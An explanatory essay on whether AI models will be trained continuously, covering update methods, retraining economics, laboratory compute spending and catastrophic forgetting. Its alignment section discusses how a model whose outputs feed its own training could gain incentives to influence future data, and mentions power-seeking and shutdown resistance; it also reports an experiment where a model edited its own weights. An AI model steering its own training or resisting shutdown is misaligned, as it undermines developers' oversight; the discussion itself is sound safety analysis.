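# Will AI Models Be Trained Continuously? The Economics of Retraining, Search Tools and Self-Improving Training Loops

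## What it means to train a model continuously

Continuous training means repeatedly changing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while people use the model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly finish training a model before releasing it, then replace it with a newer one some months later. They could instead update released models continually with new data, or have AI systems do part of the training work, so that a model helps improve itself or its successor. How far developers take either approach will depend largely on how much an update costs and how much they lose by keeping an old model in service.

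### How developers make and serve a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) through the network, which predicts each next token. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the tokens that actually came next. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but not yet at following instructions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the resources needed to build a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

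Post-training covers everything after that. The developer trains the base model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then usually applies reinforcement learning (RL), which makes high-reward behaviour more likely and low-reward behaviour less likely. Throughout, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Testers compare the checkpoints, and the developer releases one to the public.

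From then on the weights stay frozen. Answering a request (inference) uses the weights without altering them, so praising or correcting a chatbot does not change the model itself, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, points out. The model also has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing. But the product around the model can still change. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content filters and web access.

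Commercial laboratories rarely publish a full timetable of a training run, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the institute's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, roughly 47 for the base model and nine for post-training, and cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. After the release, the institute continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as version 3.1. At the same hourly rate, the extra training comes to about $226,000, or 8% of the original cost. It was an update in place, since it started from the existing weights.

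### Six ways to change a deployed system

A developer can change how a deployed system behaves, or teach it something new, in several ways. These run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Update | What the developer does | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions placed before every conversation | No |
| Memory file or retrieval | Stores text outside the model and puts relevant passages into its input | No |
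| Small added adapter | Trains a small set of extra weights beside the original ones | The original weights stay; new ones join them |
| Further post-training | Resumes supervised fine-tuning or RL from the current checkpoint | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | Resumes next-token prediction on a large body of new text | Yes |
| Retraining from scratch | Starts again from random weights on old and new data together | Yes, all of them |

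Anthropic's *System prompts* documents the cheapest kind of update, a change to the text that the company places at the start of every conversation in its Claude apps. Anthropic revises this text periodically, but developers who reach the same models through its programming interface do not get the revisions. A prompt can supply facts that a model lacks. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, an earlier version had a line about the Trump presidency, which Anthropic dropped when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 because the new model's knowledge ran to January 2026.

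Memory features work in much the same way. When Claude appears to remember a user, the software has fetched notes from a separate database and placed them in the input. Reading those notes does not change the model's weights. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a paper on learning from logged conversations, starts from the observation that a model may improve its answer while a user's correction is in its input, but the improvement disappears when the correction is removed. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares learning facts in the weights with reading them in the prompt. The researchers train a model on twenty facts, one at a time, then ask it questions with no fact in the prompt, so any correct answer must come from the weights. For comparison, the original model answers the same questions with the relevant fact in the prompt.

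An adapter sits between the two approaches. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a large table of weights unchanged and learns a correction to it, stored as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and thin tables eight numbers wide, training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, and adds that no reasonable number of them will turn it into a manual on an unrelated subject.

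Further post-training can take little compute compared with pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 chip-hours of post-training out of 2.788 million in total, or about 0.2%. For the smaller *EngGPT2* (2026), the share was about 1.6%. These figures probably understate how much compute leading developers now use for post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use.

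The order of the middle rungs is loose because developers choose how long each run lasts. Olmo 3 had a "midtraining" stage, which trained an already pretrained model on 100 billion tokens of selected text. This is technically the same as a short run of continued pretraining, and it took about a day and a half, compared with nine days for post-training. Continued pretraining is more expensive in practice because it changes the model that post-training builds on, so the developer usually has to repeat the post-training.

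Sources disagree on how often developers need to retrain a model in full. *Transformer* writes that they have to retrain it on everything it already learned plus the new material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes continual fine-tuning and external databases as the way to keep large models current without repeating pretraining. Olmo 3.1 is evidence that developers do release updates made by further training an existing model. *Transformer*'s account fits better when there is a lot of new material, because training on new data alone tends to erase older abilities.

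### Frequent releases, continuous loops and self-improvement

How often new models come out is weak evidence of how they are trained, though people often call frequent releases "continuous training." A laboratory could publish a model every month and freeze each one on the day it appears. Olmo 3.1 was released as a new model after Olmo 3, but it came from running an existing RL recipe for longer, and its weights are as fixed as Olmo 3's.

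In a continuous training loop, developers repeatedly update the deployed model's weights using data from live use or other new data. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* describes the data for such a loop as a log in which each entry holds the user's task, the model's answer and the user's next message. Training on this log once is an ordinary update. The process becomes a loop when the updated model is deployed and the next round of training uses its new conversations.

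In a self-improving training loop, a model produces the data, code or research used to train itself or its successor. This doesn't require users, and the deployed model can stay frozen while it writes exercises for the next one. In SEAL, a 2025 system by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, the model writes its own training data and then trains on it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, with training tools switched off, and let it edit them directly. The best edit raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But this was not a loop, because every session began again from the original weights and the gains never accumulated. The newspaper found no independent replication.

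### Two positions on where this leads

Some people expect constant retraining, and there is a good commercial argument for it. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) opens by claiming that modern language models are "unlikely to remain fixed after deployment". A deployed model becomes more outdated after its training cutoff, and its staleness cost, the value lost by not replacing it with a newer one, grows as the world changes and rivals release new models. Meanwhile, the developer collects a record of where the model failed customers and how they corrected it, which no web crawl contains. A developer that uses this record to improve the model's weights gains users, who then generate more of it. Notes and search results are not obviously a substitute for training, because much of what an experienced worker has learned is skill, which is hard to write down. The podcaster Dwarkesh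 Patel has called the lack of continual learning (learning from new experience without losing the old) a "huge huge problem" for language models, and Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him. The expense of pretraining is a weak objection, since most updates would not repeat it. Three more weeks of RL cost the Olmo team a small fraction of what the original model did.

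The other camp expects developers to train rarely and let models look things up. A search index can add this morning's news without a training run, and an operator can delete a wrong entry from a database far more easily than from a model's weights. One well-trained general model with good tools can serve millions of people with different needs, whereas a weight update made for some of them affects all of them. Others can also test a fixed model and build on it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies "loss of certification" as the main drawback of learning in deployment, because every benchmark report and safety review refers to one particular set of weights. Skill may not require weight updates either. Nathan Lambert, one of the Olmo 3 researchers, calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe" (an irresistible distraction for clever people) and expects that scaling up present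 systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz holds that models would still transform the world without continual learning.

Some of this testimony supports narrower claims than it first appears to. Patel argues that continual learning would be valuable, but he doubts that anyone will achieve it within the next few years. Lambert's argument from scaling assumes a supply of new and larger models, so it counts against updating deployed models but hardly against training. The two camps are also often discussing different kinds of update. A developer could pretrain a base model once a year, post-train it every few weeks and refresh its search index hourly, and each camp could cite the result as support for its view. Their main disagreement is over whether skills and experience gained in use have to go into the weights to be worth much, and whether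 developers can put them there without damaging the model.

### Why the schedule bears on alignment

The source of the training data matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, the pseudonymous researcher janus (2023) distinguished three senses in which a language model might be short-sighted. It might not consider the future at all, it might value only the accuracy of its next prediction, or it might be consequence-blind, meaning that it chooses its outputs without regard to anything they cause. janus argues that pretraining does not produce the first two kinds, because predicting a move in a chess game requires thinking several moves ahead and the standard network design rewards early computation that helps with later tokens. But the goal of pretraining on human text is consequence-blind, because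 the text already exists and the model's outputs cannot change it.

Caspar Oesterheld gave a toy example in a reply to janus, simplified here. Suppose that in some context the next word is A half the time and B half the time. The word after A is always the same, while the word after B is hard to guess. A model that tried to make later words easier to predict would favour A. Training on fixed text does not reward this, because it scores the second prediction with the true first word in place, whatever the model guessed. Favouring A therefore lowers accuracy on the first word without improving it on the second. More generally, a model that fully ignored the effects of its outputs would have no reason to gather power or resist shutdown as a means to some later end.

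The assumption of consequence-blindness weakens once a model's outputs feed its training. If text from a model that favours certain outputs goes into the next dataset, that dataset is easier to predict. A single training step still cannot reward the model for this, because it treats its batch of data as fixed. The model gains an incentive to influence later results when selection spans several rounds, for instance when a developer keeps whichever version scores best after several cycles of deployment and retraining, or when an RL reward depends on how users behave later. Oesterheld notes that the incentive could also arise more directly if training scored the model's second prediction given its own first word and passed the correction back through that word. This would push the model to choose a first word that improves its second prediction. janus says only that consequence-blindness "partially"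 breaks down, and considers the effect unclear both in theory and in practice.

The argument has other limits. It concerns pretraining, but RL already rewards a model for the effects of its outputs, at least within a single task, and janus concedes that developers may find pure imitation uncompetitive. Training on a consequence-blind goal can also produce a network that pursues something else and so isn't consequence-blind. Even a perfectly consequence-blind predictor of human text would imitate power-seeking people when the text called for it. The post is conceptual, and its only experiments were informal tests of the second kind of short-sightedness, from which janus had no numbers to share.

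The more often a model is retrained, the sooner its own behaviour comes back to it as training data. Rare retraining doesn't prevent this, since the web already holds a great deal of machine-written text. One commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* had worried less while large training runs were "not economical to do often", but changed their mind after seeing how well cheap adapters worked, though they had not developed the point into a full argument. With yearly pretraining on web text, a model's own words return late and make up a small share of the data, whereas with nightly training on users' replies, almost every new example is a reaction to something the model said the day before.

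## What training costs and when another run pays for itself

A developer deciding how often to retrain a model must weigh the price of an update against the staleness cost of going without one. Companies that run fraud detectors or price predictors face the same choice on a smaller scale, and a few researchers have formulated it as a decision problem that leads to a simple formula for how long to wait between updates. The budgets of the large laboratories give some idea of the formula's inputs, although Anthropic's accounts do not separately list the most useful one, the price of a single training run.

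### Keep the old model or train a new one

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of a real estate firm that uses a model to predict house prices. If the firm's customers ask only about mansions, and studio apartments change in price but mansions don't, the model is out of date, but retraining it would hardly improve the answers customers see. Drift detectors, the usual tools for deciding when to retrain, trigger retraining when a model's errors on new data rise, so they would retrain here for almost no benefit.

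The two researchers therefore count only the staleness that affects the questions people ask. For each query, they take the model's error on every recent data point, weight it by how similar that point is to the query, and average the results. They then subtract the same average calculated on the older data that the model learned from. This corrects for some questions being harder than others. If customers start asking harder questions while the market doesn't change, the model will make more mistakes, but a new model trained on the same market would make them too.

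To compare retraining with errors, the operator has to measure both in the same unit, so they decide how many wrong answers a training run is equivalent to. In the paper's example, training takes five seconds and the operator treats that as equivalent to 150 wrong answers, or 30 per second.

With both costs in one unit, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis arrange them in a matrix. The numbers in this small version are invented.

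| | Used in month 0 | Used in month 1 | Used in month 2 | Used in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained in month 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Model trained in month 1 | – | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Model trained in month 2 | – | – | 6 | 1 |
| Model trained in month 3 | – | – | – | 6 |

The 6s on the diagonal are the cost of training a new model. The numbers to their right are the staleness cost of keeping that model in later months. Dashes mark months before the model is trained, when it can't be used. A schedule uses one model in each month, and its total cost is the sum of the matching cells. Training only once costs 6 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 20. Retraining every month costs 24. The cheapest schedule retrains once, in month 2, and costs 6 + 1 + 6 + 1 = 14.

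An operator can fill in the whole matrix only in hindsight. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis use the best schedule in hindsight as a benchmark and offer an algorithm, CARA, that decides whether to retrain as data arrive. CARA tunes a rule on past months and applies it to new ones. One version retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, another when the staleness cost accumulated since the last training does, and a third at regular intervals. On synthetic data, CARA performed about as well as the hindsight schedule. On real datasets, it was more accurate than the drift detectors and retrained less often, so its total costs were lower.

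Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, criticize CARA for treating the task as equally hard throughout and the data as nearly unchanging, and for needing some of the data that would go into the retrained model. Their method adds up the cost of mistakes and the cost of retraining over a fixed number of periods. The decision then depends heavily on the ratio of the price of retraining to what the operator would lose in one period if every prediction were wrong. For example, a payments company that checks 100,000 transactions a month and loses $50 on each error would lose $5 million in a month if it got every one wrong, so a $100,000 retraining has a ratio of 0.02. To break even, the new model must lower the error rate by two percentage points for one month, or by half a point for four months.

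The hard part is predicting how much better a new model would be before training it. A company typically has ten to twenty past models and datasets to learn from, which is too few for most machine-learning methods. Regol and colleagues fit a very simple model, such as a linear regression, to this record. It predicts a model's error from when the company trained it, when customers use it, the gap between the two dates and some statistics on how the data have shifted. It gives a range of likely errors instead of a single figure, and the decision to retrain depends partly on the width of that range. The researchers tested the method on classification tasks, using five real datasets and two synthetic ones, and report that it consistently beat existing methods on all seven. Drift detectors worked well when retraining was cheap but triggered it far too often when it was expensive.

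Both papers deal with small classification models, whose errors are easy to count. The cost of keeping an old model is harder for a chatbot developer to estimate, because it has trained only a handful of large models and much of what it loses is business that goes to a rival, which no test dataset measures. But the developer can still frame the choice in the same way, and Regol and colleagues allow the "retrained" model to come from any procedure, including light fine-tuning of the old one.

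### A rule of thumb for the interval

Without a long record of past errors, a developer can still get a rough answer by assuming that staleness grows in a straight line. Say that an update costs K, and that each month of age adds c to the monthly loss. A new model loses nothing. After one month the developer is losing c per month, after two months 2c, and so on. Over an interval of T months, these losses add up to the area of a triangle with base T and height cT, which is cT²/2. Adding the price of the update and dividing by the number of months gives the average monthly cost:

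K/T + cT/2

A longer interval spreads the price of the update over more months, which lowers K/T, but it raises the average staleness loss, cT/2. The sum is lowest when the two parts are equal, and solving for T gives the best interval:

T = √(2K/c)

Inventory managers use the same formula, called the "economic order quantity", to balance the cost of placing an order against the cost of storing goods.

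For a hypothetical developer with c set at $10 million, a one-month-old model loses $10 million a month and a ten-month-old model loses $100 million a month.

| Price of one update (K) | Best interval (T) | Average monthly spending on updates | Average monthly staleness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 10 months | $50 million | $50 million |
| $20 million | 2 months | $10 million | $10 million |
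| $0.2 million | About 6 days | $1 million | $1 million |

Because of the square root, the interval changes much less than the price. The cheapest update in the table costs 1/2,500 as much as the most expensive one, but the developer makes it only 50 times as often, so total spending on updates falls.

Retraining somewhat earlier or later than the formula recommends also adds little to the cost. With the $500 million update, retraining every five months or every twenty months costs an average of $125 million a month, only 25% more than the best schedule. A developer can therefore move a release by several weeks for unrelated reasons and lose very little. The formula is more useful for deciding whether to retrain every few days or every few months than for choosing between eight months and ten.

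At the best interval, the losses accumulated since the last update equal K, the price of training a new model. This suggests keeping a running total of the losses from using the old model and retraining when the total reaches K. This policy is the accumulated-threshold version of CARA, with the threshold set to K. Unlike a fixed calendar, it also handles losses that arrive unevenly.

Sometimes a developer should not update a model at all. Regol and colleagues prove that the best schedule never contains more retrainings than the number of periods minus √(K/c), where c now stands for the largest gain that one period of newer data can bring. With the $500 million update, √(K/c) is about 7.1 months, so a developer that plans to withdraw a product within eight months should not retrain it. This bound is loose, because under the straight-line assumption, one retraining halfway through the product's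 remaining life, T, saves cT²/4, which exceeds $500 million only if T is more than about 14 months. A very different successor may be less than 14 months away, in which case it makes little sense for a laboratory to spend heavily on the current generation.

### What the formula leaves out

A straight line describes competition poorly, because a model can hold its position for weeks and then lose much of its appeal on the day a rival releases something better. If rivals' releases come at random, the expected loss still grows roughly in a straight line, so the formula gives a reasonable long-run budget. But a developer can do better than a fixed schedule by keeping a finished checkpoint in reserve and releasing it when a rival releases a new model.

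The formula also assumes that every update brings the loss back to zero, which overstates what training can do. If a rival has found a better method, retraining with the old method on newer data will not close the gap. Staleness cost covers only what the developer could fix by training now. Fixing the rest requires research, so a laboratory that has run out of new ideas gains little from another run, even if the run is cheap.

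Training runs can also fail. If half produce nothing worth releasing, each successful update costs twice as much on average, and the best interval between updates grows by 41%, from 10 months to 14 in the example above.

Some costs do not shrink with the size of the training run. If testing and legal review cost $20 million per release, the $0.2 million update would make sense only every two months instead of every six days. A search tool can reduce the staleness cost without any training. If it removed three-quarters of that cost, the interval between updates would double.

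Because chips are scarce, training may cost a developer more than K, which the formula treats as a price the developer can look up. A developer that cannot serve all its customers loses sales when it moves chips to training, and those sales may be worth more than the rent on the chips. How much more depends on the developer's budget.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025.

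| Billions of dollars | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from customers | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Total compute bill, including infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Part spent on serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Part spent on free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Part spent on training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

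Anthropic disclosed the figures in the top three rows. Tom's Hardware estimated the other two and reached $5.93 billion by subtracting the costs of serving and free access from the total. On that estimate, about two-thirds of the compute bill went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

The filing does not break down the $5.93 billion any further. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether most of the money went on a few very large training runs or on thousands of small experiments, or how much paid for Claude to work for Anthropic's staff. The filing therefore gives no value for K. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimates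 that, during one week in July, safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute and AI-driven research took about 12%. Those categories do not isolate the price of a training run either.

The filing provides a check on older, leaked numbers. The research institute Epoch AI had relied on press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and on a reported profit margin that implied another $2.7 billion on inference, for a total of $6.8 billion. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic put its compute and infrastructure bill for that year at $7.3 billion in the filing. The leaked total was therefore about right, though this comparison does not confirm the split between training and inference.

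Anthropic reported its third-quarter results on 2 November. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter (The Tribune, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*), more than in the first half of the year. About half of this, $5.0 billion, went on expensive capacity rented at short notice. Anthropic gave that spending as a main reason for its return to an operating loss, along with $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI's compute spending is growing more slowly than Anthropic's, at about three times a year (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

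By 10 November, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Tom's Hardware lists the main contracts, and Anthropic has no general right to withdraw from most of them. When a company has to pay for chips whether it uses them or not, the cost of a training run depends on what else the chips could have been used for, much more than on their rental price.

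Chips used for training could currently earn a lot by serving customers instead. Anthropic states in the filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the first half of 2026, it took in about $6.80 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. If the next dollar spent on serving would have earned as much, using $20 million of chips for an update would mean giving up about $137 million in sales. Using that figure as K in the illustrative example raises the best interval from two months to a little over five. The true cost is probably lower, because the next customers served may bring in less revenue than the average one and because Anthropic pays sales partners a share of its revenue.

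Computing capacity could instead exceed demand within a year or two. Anthropic warns investors that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to support it. A training run on chips that would otherwise sit idle costs little more than the electricity it uses. Overbuilding would therefore encourage more frequent training, even if the company's finances looked worse.

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. The journalist Ed Zitron reported on its audited statement for 2025, and the Financial Times verified his reporting. According to a summary by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. These totals don't show how much one training run cost.

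OpenAI has disclosed the electric power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a close relative of the H100. A fleet the size of OpenAI's could supply that much computing in less than two hours, although nobody could spread a single run across all of it. Training a model that made headlines for its quality in 2024 would now be a small job for the largest laboratories, which choose to train much bigger ones.

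### Does expensive training mean rare training?

The interval between training runs depends on K divided by c, so expensive training means rare training only if the staleness cost has not risen as well. The common argument that developers will train as little as they can because training is so expensive leaves out the staleness cost.

Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while its compute bill rose nearly fourfold. If the price of a training run rose in step with the compute bill, and the staleness cost in step with revenue, the best interval between runs would have fallen to about half its earlier length, even though each run became more expensive. Both assumptions are guesses, but a company that sells more does have more to lose from an outdated product.

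The illustrative staleness cost of $10 million may be low for a company of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $5.7 billion a month. If each month of a model's age cost the company 1% of that, c would be $57 million, and a $500 million update would pay for itself about every four months. If the update cost $5 billion, the interval would be about 13 months. Nobody outside the company knows which price is closer to the truth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost of building a leading system in the hundreds of millions of dollars, which would favour the shorter interval, but compute budgets are growing quickly.

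People who make this argument also tend to confuse the price of a training run with the price of the research behind it. DeepSeek said the chip-hours it reported, worth about $5.6 million at $2 each, cover only the official training of the model and exclude earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of total research and development compute at each of three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. It also tested whether companies that follow the leaders need fewer experiments and can devote a larger share of compute to final runs. MiniMax's numbers fit this idea but Z.ai's do not, so the question remains open.

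If final runs also take a minority of the compute at Anthropic, a tight budget is a weaker reason to train rarely. The company's estimated spending on training, research and internal use averaged almost $1 billion a month in the first half of 2026. A $500 million run every ten months would use about 5% of that, and a $20 million update every two months would use about 1%. Most of the research spending continues whether or not the company releases anything. Once experiments have produced an improvement, putting it into a model adds only the cost of the final run and the release.

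Experiments and training runs use the same chips, so a laboratory that updates its model every week may have to delay the experiments that would make next year's model better. If chips yield more when used for research than for frequent updates, the developer should train less often than the formula implies, because K should include the value of the research it gave up. The published figures don't show how large this effect is.

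The price also varies greatly with the kind of update, as the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Olmo show. A developer that can make both cheap and expensive updates will make them on different schedules. Suppose a $20 million round of post-training can fix $8 million of the illustrative $10 million staleness cost, and fixing the other $2 million takes a new base model, which costs $500 million. The best schedule is then a round of post-training about every two months and a new base model about every 22 months. If the developer could only retrain from scratch, it would do so every ten months. Adding the cheap option cuts the average monthly cost from $100 million to about $63 million and more than doubles the time between expensive runs.

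So each camp in the debate over retraining is partly right. High costs do make pretraining rarer, partly by moving developers towards frequent post-training. The size of this shift depends on how much of the staleness a cheap update can fix, and the 80% in the example is an assumption. If customers mostly want knowledge and abilities that come from pretraining, cheap updates help little and the developer returns to roughly the ten-month schedule.

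OpenAI appears to have made a trade of this kind with GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a model from earlier the same year. It believes OpenAI had found that expanding post-training on a smaller model would, at that point, bring larger gains than pretraining a larger one. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, so both the comparison and the explanation are outside inferences. Epoch AI also expected training compute to probably rise again with GPT-6.

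Heavier post-training weakens the case for constant updates. As developers put more computing into it, post-training becomes less like the cheap step in the DeepSeek-V3 figures. If a competitive round of reinforcement learning costs $200 million instead of $20 million, the best interval between rounds roughly triples. Developers could still make small updates in between, but these would have to deliver a gain that customers notice.

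A new model can also pay for itself by being cheaper to run. Anthropic says a task costs about 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, because of lower prices and better efficiency. The effect on Anthropic's own costs is not public, but it spent about $400 million a month on serving customers in the first half of 2026. A model that reduced this by 10% would save $40 million a month, enough to repay a $20 million update in two weeks and a $500 million run in about a year. While customers are waiting for capacity, the chips it freed would be worth more than the money saved.

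Companies can delay training for reasons other than cost. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026).

### The pressure from rivals

Perhaps the strongest commercial reason to train models often is that no laboratory stays ahead for long. Epoch AI found that the lead in AI capabilities changed hands between developers 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that pace, a laboratory that released a new model every ten months would see the lead change hands about six times between releases.

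However, the lead can change often without any one developer training continuously. If four laboratories each took the lead with a new model every 28 weeks, and they spaced their releases evenly, the lead would change every seven weeks, even if every model stayed frozen between releases. The count of lead changes measures the pace of the whole industry, which can be several times faster than a single company's.

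It is also unclear how much a developer loses when it falls to second place. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then grew by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of the slowdown to a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. He writes that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also cites data retention problems with another Claude model and claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation. One quarter of revenue data is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

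Even if Mowshowitz is right, the episode is a poor argument for frequent training. Anthropic had released three Opus models in fairly quick succession, and by his account customers liked none of them much. Anthropic's problem was the models' quality rather than their age, so a fourth update of the same kind would presumably have helped no more than the others.

Customers may be less likely to switch providers than the frequent changes in the lead suggest. The Indian Express explains the filing's net revenue retention figure, which was about 900% in September 2026. For every $100 that customers had spent with Anthropic a year earlier, the same group, including those who had left, was now spending about $900. Most of that growth came while the lead was changing every few weeks. A brief spell in second place evidently did not drive customers away in large numbers, though they might have spent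 even more if Anthropic had stayed ahead.

Competition can still push developers to train more often than they would choose to as a group. When a developer wins customers from a rival with a slightly better model, it counts the whole gain as a return on training, but much of that gain is the rival's loss. The rival then has the same reason to respond. If all developers slowed down together, each could spend less on training and keep roughly the same market share, but one that slowed down alone would risk losing customers. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

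## What goes wrong when a trained model is trained further

Updating an existing model usually costs far less than retraining from scratch, so a developer that could keep updating the same model would seldom need to start again. But new training changes the weights that the model's existing abilities depend on. A model trained only on new material tends to get worse at what it could do before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. After many rounds of training, some networks also become worse at learning anything new. Researchers have several remedies for forgetting, but each requires extra compute or memory, or reduces the model's quality.

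### How new training erases old abilities

A model with only two weights can show the mechanism. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 1. In the old data, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2, which the model predicts. In the new data, the first input is 1, the second is 0 and the right answer is 3, but the model predicts 1.

Training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. The second weight is multiplied by zero in the new example, so its gradient is zero and it stays at 1. The first weight rises to 3, and the model now gets the new example right. But on the old example, it now predicts 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

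The model could have gotten both examples right with weights of 3 and −1. Training did not reach those weights because the error it was reducing did not include the old example. If the old example had stayed in the data, its gradient would have pushed the second weight down as the first went up.

In a language model, most of the billions of weights contribute to many abilities, so training on almost any new text changes weights that old abilities depend on. Sometimes this helps, as when training on one programming language improves performance in another. When it harms an old ability, nothing in the new data corrects the damage, which can build up over thousands of batches.

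A model that fails at an old task may still retain some of what it learned about it. In experiments reported by UC San Diego (2022), the sleep researcher Maxim Bazhenov and colleagues gave neural networks an offline "sleep" phase between tasks. During this phase, the networks received noisy input, and a simple local rule adjusted their connections without using correct answers. This restored performance on old tasks that the networks had otherwise forgotten, so some trace of those tasks must have survived in the weights.

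### How a network becomes worse at learning

Researchers call a network's declining capacity to learn "loss of plasticity". One cause is easiest to see in networks whose units output zero whenever their total input is negative. If training makes a unit's input negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then don't affect the error, so the gradients for those weights are zero. Training can't make the unit active again unless changes elsewhere in the network alter its input. As more units get stuck at zero, the network has fewer left to learn with.

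Weights can also grow during long training, so a step of the same size changes each one proportionally less. A developer can reset little-used units to random values, which takes little compute but discards whatever those units still contributed. Many language models use smoother units that rarely switch off completely, so inactive units may matter less for them.

### A test on eleven years of web pages

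*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested updating in place over many more rounds than earlier work on language models. The researchers, from Apple and the University of Washington, used 114 successive releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dating from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model on the first release, then updated it on each of the other 113 in order. The largest models had 3 billion parameters. The longest runs used 440 billion tokens, with 110 billion for the first release and about 2.9 billion for each update.

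For comparison, the team trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on an equal mix of all the crawls available by its cutoff. For each crawl, they tested the latest model available at that time, as if a developer retrained every two years and served the latest model in between. Training all seven took 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as the longest updating run.

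The team measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter models, relative to one trained from scratch on all 114 crawls. A score of 0.08 means perplexity was about 8% higher than that model's, and a negative score means it was lower. Each score is an average over the whole sequence of updates.

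| Training method | Older crawls | Current crawl | Future crawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New data only, with ever smaller steps | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Half new data, half old | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Equal shares of every crawl so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Half new data, half old, with ever smaller steps | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
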